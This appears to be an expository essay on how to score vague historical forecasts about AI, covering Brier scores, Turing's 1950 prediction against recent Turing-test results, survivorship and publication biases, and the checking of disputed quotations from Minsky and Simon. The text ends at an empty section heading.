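# Methods for scoring vague historical predictions about thinking machines

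## What the early predictions said and why they are hard to score

People began making predictions about thinking machines almost as soon as the first electronic digital computers ran in the 1940s. Some expected artificial intelligence (AI) to match the human intellect within a few decades. Others worried about what such machines would do to work, war and human control. The optimists now have a reputation for being badly wrong, and at least one of the worriers has a reputation for foresight. It is hard to tell whether they deserve these reputations, because most of what they wrote didn't specify an exact event, date or probability.

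The predictions of five authors matter most here. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He warned that automatic machinery would reduce the value of human labour and would pursue its assigned goals too literally. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who helped write some of the first AI programs, forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, predicted that by about 2000 computers would pass for people in a fair share of short typed conversations. I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, guessed at dates for a machine that could design machines better than itself. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem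 of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources for many such remarks while studying past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. His impression was that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers commonly exaggerate it.

### The four parts of a scorable forecast

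A forecast that anyone can score without argument has four parts: an event, a deadline, a probability, and the conditions under which it applies. Suppose somebody had written in 1957: "If governments keep paying for the research, there is an 80% chance that a computer will beat the world chess champion in a match by the end of 1967." The forecast would have failed, because governments kept paying for the research and no computer beat the champion by the deadline.

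*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) addressed a half-century dispute among meteorologists over how to grade weather forecasts. The measure now called the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave to an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The imaginary chess forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64; had the computer won, it would have scored (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Because the difference is squared, exaggerating one's confidence worsens the expected score. Someone who believes 80% and says 80% can expect an average score of 0.16, but would expect 0.20 if they said 100%.

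Few statements from the period come close to this form. If the predicted event is vague, two careful graders can grade different claims. Simon said in 1957 that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive" with the range to which people had applied their minds. Muehlhauser read the remark in context and still found it unclear what Simon meant.

A missing deadline does more harm, because a prediction without one can never be scored as wrong. Until it comes true, it counts as unresolved, like a prediction whose deadline has not yet passed. This matters for any comparison between optimists and worriers, because the optimists were more willing to give dates.

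When a prediction has no stated probability, a grader cannot tell how confident the predictor was. Minsky said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass us in general intelligence within "our lifetime", and "may" could mean 5% or 95%. The grader can still calculate a hit rate, the share of a person's graded predictions that came true, but it gives guesses and firm convictions equal weight.

If an author leaves out the conditions a prediction depends on, defenders can add some later, for example by claiming that it would have come true if the funding had lasted. If the author does state them, the prediction is conditional (B will follow if A happens), and nobody can test it until A happens.

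### Four types of prediction

Many early statements were never meant as dated forecasts. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) counts anything that constrains what we expect of the future as a prediction, and sorts predictions about AI into four types.

Timelines and outcome predictions are claims about when AI will reach some milestone. One example is Turing's forecast, shortened here to the claim that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000. Scenarios are conditional predictions, such as the claim that if we build a human-level AI (a machine able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) that is easy to copy and cheap to run, mass unemployment will follow. Plans are also conditional, but the condition is that somebody tries a particular method of building an AI, such as scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. Issues and metastatements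 include obstacles, proofs of impossibility and remarks about the field as a whole, for instance the physicist David Deutsch's claim that AI will require a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology.

Only timelines include a deadline, and just 95 of the 257 AI predictions in the database that Armstrong and Sotala used gave a timeline. Some of the others may contain nothing to score. For example, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument holds that running a program is never enough for understanding, and a machine that behaved exactly like a human being would not refute it. Wiener's warnings fall mostly under scenarios and issues, while Simon's best-known forecasts fall under timelines, so a grader who keeps only the predictions that are easy to grade will end up with a record of the optimists.

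### Turing's forecast of 1950

Turing's prediction is the best specified of the period, but even it leaves much to argue about. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and has to say which is which. In the first version, the players are a man and a woman, and the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part.

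Turing believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to programme computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

Turing's prediction gives an event with a numerical threshold, a rough deadline of 2000 and something like a condition, the storage capacity, but no probability. The 70% measures how often interrogators would be right, so it is part of the event and not Turing's confidence in it. He expresses that confidence only as "I believe". If the forecast fails, a grader who reads those words as 60% gives him a squared-error penalty of 0.36, and one who reads them as 90% gives him 0.81.

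A few lines later, Turing made a second forecast, that by the end of the century educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This forecast also has a date, but it includes no measurable outcome. Turing did not say whose opinion he meant or how rare contradiction would have to become.

By 2000 the first forecast had failed. The main evidence is the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in Boston in 1991, in which human judges questioned chatbots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the entrants had come nowhere near Turing's standard, and fairly unsubtle questions gave them away. Most graders will want to read the forecast as a claim that somebody would have written such a program by then. If Turing predicted only that one would be *possible*, the fact that nobody wrote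 it would not prove him wrong, and the forecast could hardly fail at any date.

In 1991 the program PC Therapist fooled half of its judges, nine years ahead of Turing's deadline. In 2014 Eugene Goostman fooled 33%, which led to claims that it had passed the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discounts both results because the trials were so small. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?* reported that the best Loebner result up to then came in 2008, when the top program fooled 3 of 12 judges. The judges were therefore right 75% of the time. If the program had fooled one more judge, the figure would have been 67%, which is within Turing's limit. Turing did not say how many conversations he would require, so a grader has to choose a number.

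A much larger trial came a quarter of a century after the deadline. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give the full account of experiments they first reported in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Interrogators chatted for up to five minutes with a human and an AI system side by side and then chose the one they thought was human. Some of the language models had only brief instructions to seem human. Others had a "persona" prompt as well, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Over 1,023 games, interrogators made the right choice this often:

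| System | Online workers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 24% | 31% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 35% | 55% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 53% | 74% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 58% | 72% |
| ELIZA | 73% | 82% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 75% | 83% |

With the persona prompt, interrogators identified both models correctly far less than 70% of the time. Jones and Bergen set a stricter standard than Turing's forecast, counting a model as passing only if interrogators did no better than chance, and both models met it. The short time limit does not explain the result, because in a further study with fifteen-minute games, interrogators were right 41% of the time against GPT-5 and 44% against LLaMa, but 83% against ELIZA. So what Turing described has happened, about twenty-five years later than he predicted.

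Without the persona, GPT-4.5 meets Turing's 70% limit among online workers, who identified it correctly 58% of the time, but misses it among students, at 72%. LLaMa shows the same split. Jones and Bergen point out that Turing gave no hint whether his "average interrogator" was a layperson or an expert, so it is unclear which group's result should count. They suggest that the students may have done better because they shared a campus and its slang with the human players. Online workers correctly identified ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in 53 of 73 games, and two fewer correct answers would have put it within the limit that Turing set for 2000.

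In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran the imitation game in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit. They expected judges to identify the model because it had less training data in Finnish, but of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The judges relied heavily on colloquial language as a sign of a human author, which misled them more often than it helped. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the result of such a test depends on the judge as well as the machine. If so, the meaning of "an average interrogator" will change from decade to decade as people get used to talking with machines.

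Turing's storage figure also needs interpreting. He measured storage in bits, so his 10⁹ comes to about 125 megabytes. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and even at one bit each they would take about 400 times as much storage. If the figure was a rough guess at what the job would need, the guess was too low, but that has little bearing on the rest of the prediction. If it was part of the claim, none of the successful models counts, and ELIZA is the only system in the table that would fit within the limit.

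The game itself is open to dispute. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online version in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a single partner. When the partner was a bot, they were right in only 60% of games. That is below the forecast's 70%, but these players judged one hidden player instead of two and had less than half the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) dismisses such results as success at "a very simple version of the Turing test", and extends most of the criticism to Jones and Bergen's work. The objection is strong against anyone who takes these results as proof of humanlike thought, but much weaker against the forecast, which concerns only how often interrogators choose correctly.

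Summaries tend to blur the difference between Turing's forecast and his test. The five minutes and the 70% describe where he thought machines would be by about 2000, not a pass mark for the test. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in 1952 he expected a machine to need at least 100 years to pass the unrestricted test, and no reported trial has yet met his specifications. The claim that "an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000" is therefore an unfair basis for grading him, since he put that event in 2052 or later. If Jones and Bergen's experiment counts as the real test, his 1950 forecast was too optimistic and his 1952 forecast too pessimistic.

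### The order of work

A grader has to make more of these rulings when statements are vaguer than Turing's, and their timing matters. The grader first collects statements under a rule that does not favour the famous ones, then checks each against its source, because a few well-known quotations may be inventions, including one that a magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970. The grader next settles what each statement claims, dates it, and supplies a probability if the author gave none. The grader should judge the statements against events and add up the results only after finishing these steps.

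After interpreting and dating a prediction, graders should write down what would count as it coming true or failing. They should fix these resolution criteria before they start grading. Someone who already knows that GPT-4.5 without a persona fooled the online workers but not the students will find it too easy to decide which group Turing had in mind.

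## Which predictions survive to be scored

No list of past predictions is a fair sample of what people believed. A belief gets onto the list only if its holder stated it, somebody printed or kept the statement, later readers remembered it and a collector found it. Bold and surprising predictions are more likely to pass each stage. Scoring only the predictions that survive creates a distortion called survivorship bias.

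### Who speaks and who gets into print

Most early AI researchers left no forecast to score. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications in the field contained no estimate of how soon human-level AI would arrive. He thinks most of these researchers may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write about their expectations. A prediction that a thinking machine will arrive within ten years is more newsworthy than a prediction that none will arrive for a century.

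A few sceptics did comment on the subject. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that an existing computer, the IBM 704, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. Muehlhauser considers Shannon's expectations reasonable in hindsight. But neither Pierce nor Shannon gave a date, so a list of dated predictions would leave them both out.

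Researchers expressed other doubts only in private letters. The AI researcher John McCarthy wrote from Stanford University in April 1972 to his British colleague Donald Michie that programs more intelligent than humans in every way were probably possible, but that nobody knew how long they would take because some fundamental discoveries were still to come. He was outlining the position he would take that June at a meeting at Villa Serbelloni in Italy, where ten men from AI research and related industries discussed the threats that machine intelligence might pose to humanity. According to the historical study *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, participants said it was too early to speculate about the effects of their research on society. The study calls this disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to their funding. If that is right, researchers had reasons to keep quiet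 about dangers as well as slow progress, and the published record may understate both.

*Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, lists several reasons why early dates for AI get more publicity than late ones. One is that people tend to state beliefs they think others do not share, which favours very short and very long forecasts over ordinary ones. Another is that people worry more about events that seem close, so those who expect AI soon talk about it more, and publishers probably prefer the more alarming claim.

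Career choice also matters, since people who expect AI to progress quickly are more likely to go into it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that researchers working specifically on general-purpose AI typically gave dates for human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. Those other researchers gave earlier dates than a small group of people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, and a small group of futurists gave slightly earlier dates than anyone else. AI Impacts concedes that AI researchers may simply know more than outsiders, but they also make most of the predictions, so an average of published dates leans towards their view.

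Editors can remove warnings as well as forecasts. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old fears about new technology, reports that the New York Times asked Wiener in 1949 for an essay on what the machine age would be like. The editor rejected the first draft and asked for another. He rejected that one too and wanted to combine the two, but Wiener declined. Only the second draft survived, in an archive. A search limited to 1949 newspapers would miss the essay, which contains some of Wiener's plainest predictions about factories without workers.

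### What researchers said when somebody asked

Surveys reduce the first of these problems, because people who would never volunteer a forecast may still answer a question. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published the earliest known survey on human-level AI, a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. One question was how many years it would take to produce a computing system with intelligence at adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Nobody had built such a system by 2022, so the largest group was right that it would take more than 50 years. Because Michie published only totals, no individual got credit for that answer.

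The percentages come from a table in Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, and are less exact than they look. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says almost all respondents expected to wait more than 20 years, which is hard to reconcile with the 27%. The answer options may explain the disagreement, since "20 years" could have meant "within 20 years" or "in about 20 years". *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) notes that there seem to have been only five options. People who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

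Even with that allowance, the 63 people who replied to Michie's question were less optimistic than the people who published predictions. Their median answer was 50 years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* counts six public statements from before 1980, and all six put human-level AI less than 30 years away, the median wait across the whole dataset. If early predictors had been no more optimistic than later ones, each would have had an even chance of falling below that median, and all six would have done so with a probability of (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. The field's reputation for early optimism therefore rests on a handful of people, while about ten times as many of their colleagues gave answers that were typically more cautious.

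The poll cannot show what researchers believed when Simon made his forecasts in 1957, because by 1972 they had seen the field's early hopes disappointed and some may have changed their minds. Michie did not explain how the 67 were chosen, and respondents apparently gave no confidence levels. Muehlhauser knows of no other survey on the question until 2005, so for the 1950s and 1960s a grader has only the statements people volunteered.

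Michie also asked poll respondents about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied considered the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Serious concern about machines was therefore fairly common among people close to the field by 1972, and Wiener was less alone in it than his later fame suggests.

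Later surveys give a rough measure of the gap between survey answers and volunteered statements. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares seven sets of survey responses with public predictions from similar kinds of people. In three cases, the survey median fell within the range of the public predictions. In the other four, it was 23, 11 and 7 years later and 2 years earlier, an average of just under ten years later. AI Impacts describes the difference as on the order of a decade, but as less than a decade on its page about publication biases.

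This comparison is rough because AI Impacts matched the groups only approximately and one series of interviews appears on both sides. The true gap could also be larger. If someone writes that we will have AI by 2060 but thinks 2040 more likely, the dataset records 2060, while a survey that asked for a best estimate would record 2040. Since most of the data come from after 2000, a grader should not simply add ten years to a statement from the 1950s to estimate what the average researcher thought then.

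Surveys also have a selection problem, because people can decline to take part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and checked whether willingness to participate had biased the results, which nobody can now do for Michie's poll.

### How luck produces prophets

Fame adds another distortion, because with enough people making predictions, some will build up impressive records by chance. Suppose 100 people each make 20 bold predictions, and each prediction has a 5% chance of coming true. Nobody has any special insight. The average person gets 20 × 0.05 = 1 prediction right. If the predictions are independent, the chance that a given person gets exactly *k* right is C(20, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* predictions from 20. Across the 100 people,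 the expected results are:

| Correct predictions out of 20 | Expected number of people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8 |
| 1 | 37.7 |
| 2 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 6.0 |
| 4 or more | 1.6 |

One or two people will therefore probably have four or more hits, and there is an 80% chance that at least one will. Such a person has done four times as well as average and looks skilled at prediction. If we had picked that person in advance, the record would be good evidence of skill, since it had only a 1.6% chance of happening by luck. It is much weaker evidence if we noticed the person because of the hits.

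A record looks even better when people forget the misses. Someone with four hits and 16 misses has a hit rate of 20%. If later readers remember all four hits but only one of the misses, the apparent hit rate is 80%. Real predictions are also rarely independent. An author who makes four predictions that all depend on computers becoming cheap will tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong, which makes extreme records more common than in the table.

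An octopus named Paul correctly picked the winners of eight matches in a row during the 2010 World Cup. Gardner, in *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus*, notes that the odds of calling eight coin flips correctly are one in 256. With millions of people making predictions about the tournament, some perfect records were inevitable.

The usual test for luck is to see how well a forecaster does next, but that is impossible with authors who have died. A grader can run a similar test by setting aside the predictions that made an author famous and scoring the others. An author with real foresight should do well on those too.

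### When a correct call is a bad sign

Correctly predicting an extreme event may be evidence of poor judgment. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues this using a mathematical model of forecasting, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasters. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the available evidence seldom predict them. People who overreact to a single striking sign predict them more often, so they are more likely to be right when one happens. For example, if a crash occurs once in 20 years, a forecaster who predicts one every year gets credit for foreseeing it despite being wrong 19 times, while a forecaster who never predicts one is wrong only once.

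For the professional data, Denrell and Fang used economists' forecasts of figures such as inflation and interest rates, published in the Wall Street Journal. The Boston Globe's *That guy who called the big one? Don't listen to him* gives the period as July 2002 to July 2005. Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction. They compared how often each economist correctly predicted extreme outcomes with that economist's accuracy over all forecasts.

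In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with Harvard Business Review, Denrell (2013) reports that the analyst with the most correct extreme predictions (six) had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, who came closest in the last period by predicting high inflation when most forecasters expected it to be low. Sohn credited a visit to a jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

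A review on the finance blog Daily Speculations objects that three years of data are too few. It also argues that some of the 0.53 correlation between extreme hits and average error is automatic, because people who often stray far from the consensus usually make larger errors. The second objection is mathematically right, but it doesn't show that a forecaster famous for extreme hits is reliable. If people get more extreme hits by making more extreme forecasts, counting only the hits still rewards forecasters who tend to be less accurate overall.

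The time period is a more serious limitation for anyone scoring early predictions about AI. The economists repeatedly forecast the same few numbers over short periods, and the consensus was usually a good guide. Predictions about a new technology decades ahead have no such steady consensus, and someone who departs from the prevailing view may have understood something that others missed. Denrell and Fang's result is therefore a reason to look for an author's misses, but not to assume that every successful forecaster had bad judgment. The result applies to warnings as much as to promises, since someone who constantly predicts disaster will eventually be able to claim a hit.

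### What collectors pick out

Many old predictions reach modern readers through collections whose editors chose entries to suit a purpose. *The Experts Speak*, by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky, contains a couple of thousand examples of experts being wrong, including the president of a computer company who saw no reason in 1977 for anyone to have a computer at home. According to Nader's *Navasky's Satire*, the book began when Navasky founded an "Institute of Expertology" and asked the public to send in examples of failed expertise. Because the book excludes successful predictions by design, its hit rate is close to zero and can't be used to estimate how often experts are right.

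Pessimists Archive treats people who worried about technology similarly. After quoting Wiener's warnings about unemployment, automatic weapons and machines that follow orders too literally, it states that his prophecies "didn't come true". The quoted warnings have no deadlines, so at most it could say that they had not come true yet. One reader made roughly this point in the comments, arguing that Wiener's generation had underestimated how hard such machines would be to build and that we are only now getting close.

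A reader of both collections would conclude that experts dismiss technologies that later succeed, and that people who fear technology are wrong too. Futurists who promote their own records favor successful predictions instead. In an essay grading well-known futurists, Dan Luu observes that poor predictors often pick out a few past predictions that were accurate, or vaguely resemble something accurate, and use them to sell their next ones.

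Researchers can omit predictions even when they are not trying to amuse or persuade. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original version of the dataset that AI Impacts edited recorded Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but not Kapor's "no". It also included people who expected AI within 70 years, but left out others in the same group who had answered "much later" or "never". AI Impacts has tried to correct this. Muehlhauser says that most of the 65 forecasts in the edited version were easy for their collectors to find, and that he came across several qualifying forecasts that were missing.

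Deadlines introduce a subtler bias, because predictions of early dates can fail sooner. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, all three 10-year predictions, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones would have failed. The average wait predicted in these six failures is just under 17 years, compared with 20 for all nine predictions. A grader who looked only at the failures would think people had been more optimistic than they were. AI Impacts uses a similar example to criticise Armstrong and Sotala, who found that failed predictions resembled the full set and inferred that recent ones were likely to be wrong in similar ways.

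### Choosing whom to score

The best protection is to choose authors by a rule unrelated to whether they were right. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well past thinkers had predicted the future. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, because they were famous for their stories, not their accuracy. Arb searched only their non-fiction for predictions, using 475 files that made up about a third of it.

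This rule removes most of the advantage an author would gain from lucky predictions. It still selects people who enjoyed speculating in public and whose work was widely read, and three authors are too few to represent anyone else. Arb could obtain only a third of their non-fiction, which may differ from the rest, for example if popular essays were easier to find in digital form.

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Using a list compiled by someone else prevented Luu from choosing people to fit a conclusion, but people get onto such a list by being known for predictions, and striking predictions attract more attention than sensible ones. Every futurist Luu examined from the list had a poor record. To find out what better predictors did differently, Luu then added, from memory, people with decent records, and acknowledged that this could introduce bias. The added group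 shows what some successful predictors had in common, but not how often people with the same habits failed.

Reading an author's whole body of work makes it possible to judge their record by more than one famous sentence. It turns up forgotten misses, cautious remarks that people rarely quote and later changes of mind. It cannot recover what the author never published or what has since been lost, like the first draft of Wiener's essay. It also does not correct for bias in which authors are chosen.

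The choice of which predictions to score matters for any comparison of Simon and Wiener, because Simon is famous partly for forecasts that failed and Wiener partly for warnings that many people think came true. A full reading of both would count Simon's forgotten successes and Wiener's forgotten mistakes, but the two would still be a poor sample of optimists and worriers. A fairer sample might include everyone who spoke at the 1961 panel, or everyone who wrote a major AI textbook. Muehlhauser suggests going through successive editions of the textbooks to see how their claims about the future changed. Many of these people would turn out to have predicted nothing, and a grader should report how many instead of dropping them from the count.

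## Checking what was actually said

Choosing authors fairly does not help if the words attributed to them are wrong. People who collect predictions often copy them from a history book or newspaper that copied them from somewhere else. Muehlhauser often found discrepancies between original sources and later accounts, and notes that the people who assembled the best-known dataset of AI predictions did much of the work without seeing the originals.

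A scorer can catch most of these errors in five steps:

1. Find the first printing. If nobody can trace a quotation to within decades of its supposed date, it may be an invention.
2. Establish when the author spoke or wrote the words, because "within ten years" runs from that day. Simon made his chess forecast in a talk in 1957, which he and his colleague Allen Newell published in 1958. The New York Review of Books quotes another remark from it and gives only the later year. Anyone who dated the chess forecast that way would move its deadline from 1967 to 1968.
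3. Read the surrounding pages for conditions, definitions and second thoughts.
4. Compare later editions. The author may have changed the wording, and a reprint can make an old forecast look new.
5. Look for a denial or correction by the author, and note its date. People have a reason to disown forecasts that failed, so a denial made before the deadline is worth more than one made afterwards.

### Minsky in Life magazine

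In November 1970, Life magazine ran *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could plan its own movements. Darrach reported that Minsky had predicted "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then begin to educate itself and reach genius level within months.

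If Minsky said this, he made one of the boldest dated forecasts of the period, with a deadline of 1978 at the latest. Many writers assume he did. The Los Angeles Times' *2001 Is Near, but ‘Hal’ Is Not* (1997) repeated the forecast as fact. It also quoted David Stork, editor of *HAL's Legacy*, then a new book, in which Minsky said the quotation was "made up". AGIRecord's *Marvin Minsky*, an entry in an online tracker of AI predictions, marks the forecast as incorrect without mentioning the dispute.

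Minsky seems to have objected immediately. Muehlhauser quotes Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, which says Minsky "vehemently denied" the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. The earliest date in the forecast was 1973, so he was not disowning a prediction that had already failed. McCorduck, in *Machines Who Think*, also describes a long rebuttal, and reports that AI researchers felt the article had victimised them with "outright lies". Muehlhauser cites the 2004 edition of McCorduck's book, which first came out in 1979. A scorer should check whether the 1979 edition contains the passage, since an earlier record of the denial would be better evidence.

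McCorduck relies mainly on Bert Raphael, a leader of the Shakey project, who said that many of the article's direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". He also disputed the opening scene, in which Darrach describes watching Shakey roll down a corridor at about four miles an hour, search several rooms and push a ramp up to a platform so that it could knock a block off. Raphael said the team was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's time there and never demonstrated anything.

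The robot's history fits Raphael's account. Cyberneticzoo, a website about early robots, has photographs of Shakey performing the block task in October 1969. It also summarises a book by Raphael, according to which the team finished the first version of the system late that year and had replaced almost everything except the vehicle by the end of 1971. So Shakey did perform the task, but Darrach may have pieced the scene together from pictures and conversations.

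The article contains other errors. Darrach misspells the robot's name throughout, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and writes that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon for months without direction from Earth. Crevier objected that Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor. The moon claim is more damaging than the wrong names, which show only carelessness, because it suggests that Darrach was willing to greatly exaggerate the technology.

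None of this proves that Darrach invented Minsky's forecast. Raphael worked in California and Minsky in Massachusetts, and in the remarks McCorduck quotes, Raphael does not say which quotations were imaginary. The text of Minsky's rebuttal is also missing. Muehlhauser asks whether anyone still has a copy. Without one, we cannot tell whether Minsky denied the whole statement or only the dates.

Darrach also claims to have checked the forecast with other AI researchers. He says many of them thought the timetable somewhat wishful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common reply. If that is true, Darrach had a forecast to show them, but he is the only source for this. The reply also fits poorly with Michie's 1972 poll, in which most respondents expected a longer wait.

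Minsky's published views don't settle the matter either. His 1967 forecast was optimistic, but its timescale was a generation, much longer than three to eight years. In *HAL's Legacy*, he described his view at the time as "realism" and cited McCarthy's remark that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, and the earliest similar remark he found from McCarthy, who gave the range as five to 500 years, is from 1977. By then the field's early hopes had failed, and Minsky may have been remembering his later opinion.

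The same doubt applies to another recollection. Late in life, Minsky described telling Stanley Kubrick, who was preparing *2001: A Space Odyssey*, that computers in 2001 would speak clearly but probably wouldn't understand very well what they were saying. If he remembered this correctly, he probably didn't expect machines to have average human intelligence by 1978, but the remark is also hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 1967.

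The evidence favours Minsky, mainly because he objected while the forecast could still have come true. A scorer should either exclude a quotation this doubtful or report the results with and without it. The difference can be large when the record is short. Suppose Minsky had four undisputed predictions, of which two came true, and an average Brier score of 0.25. If the scorer reads "quiet certitude" as 90%, a figure that itself depends on Darrach's choice of words, the Life forecast adds a penalty of 0.81. Minsky's hit rate falls from 50% to 40%, and his average Brier score worsens to (4 × 0.25 + 0.81) / 5 = 0.36.

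The scorer has to apply whichever option they choose to the whole article. Darrach also quotes Minsky as warning that people might never regain control from computers and that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." A scorer who threw out the forecast but kept the warnings would credit Minsky for his worries without counting his optimism against him, even though the same reporter is the source for both.

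### Simon's "any work" sentence

Simon did write his most quoted forecast, that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". The problems are its date and the lines people leave out.

Simon's prediction first appeared in 1960 in "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", a chapter in a book celebrating the tenth anniversary of the business school at Carnegie Tech, where he taught. He reprinted the chapter in 1965 in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* without changing "within twenty years", so anyone working from that book arrives at a deadline of 1985, as AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* does. The reprint shows that Simon still stood by the prediction, or at least had not bothered to change it, but he made it in 1960, so the deadline should be 1980.

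No machine could do all human work by either date, so the extra five years don't change a literal verdict here, though they would for a forecast that came true in 1983. A collector could also easily count the sentence more than once after finding it in reprints under different titles and dates. The bibliography in *Herbert Simon, 1916--2001*, for example, gives the 1965 book a second title, *The New Science of Management Decisions*, and dates it to the early 1960s.

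The lines around Simon's prediction matter more than its date. Simon was trying to work out what jobs people would have in twenty years, using the economic principle of comparative advantage. This holds that work should go to whoever is *relatively* better at it, even if somebody else is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or clear two loads of rubble, while a person can process 10 invoices or clear one load. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to clear one load it could process 50 invoices, while the person could process only 10 in the time they take to clear one. The firm should therefore put the person on the rubble and the machine on the invoices.

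Simon's sentence about "any work" begins with "Technologically". In the next, which begins with "Economically", he says that people will keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve flexible handling of rough surroundings. He lists some manual work, operating machinery such as earth-movers, some kinds of problem solving that nobody has reduced to a routine, and services that require meeting face to face. He expected people to be "somewhat less involved" in the day-to-day work of organisations and somewhat more involved in maintaining the systems that did it.

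Simon predicted that machines would be technically able to do any job by 1980, not that they would take every job. He thought it would still pay to employ people in many of them. Muehlhauser concludes from the passage that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI. The principle of comparative advantage doesn't establish that, because it also applies to machines that can do everything. Simon's prediction that the workplace would change "somewhat" is better evidence, because someone who expected machines to equal people at every task by 1980 would probably have predicted a larger change.

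Simon's other writing supports this account of his economic claim. In the same chapter, he wrote that people's greatest remaining advantages were a brain that could solve all kinds of problems, flexible senses and hands, and legs that could carry them over rough ground (Langlois, 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). According to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), the 1965 book also contains a theoretical result that new technology will not lower the wages of all workers, and should raise the average wage if capital becomes cheaper relative to consumer goods.

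Simon (1966) was a reply to the economist Robert Heilbroner, who had argued in a review of the book that automation threatened long-term unemployment or a glut of goods. Simon wrote that half a century of rapid technological advance had not, on balance, displaced workers from the labour market, and he called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems. He did not withdraw or qualify the technological claim. He wrote the letter 14 years before the deadline, so it was not an excuse for a failed forecast.

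A scorer who restores the context therefore has more to grade. Langlois thinks the chapter's predictions about the division of work "hold up remarkably well", and contrasts them with Simon's better-known forecasts about AI. The "any work" sentence comes from the same chapter, so a collector can make the chapter look like a failure or a success by choosing which lines to copy.

### The "five computers" line

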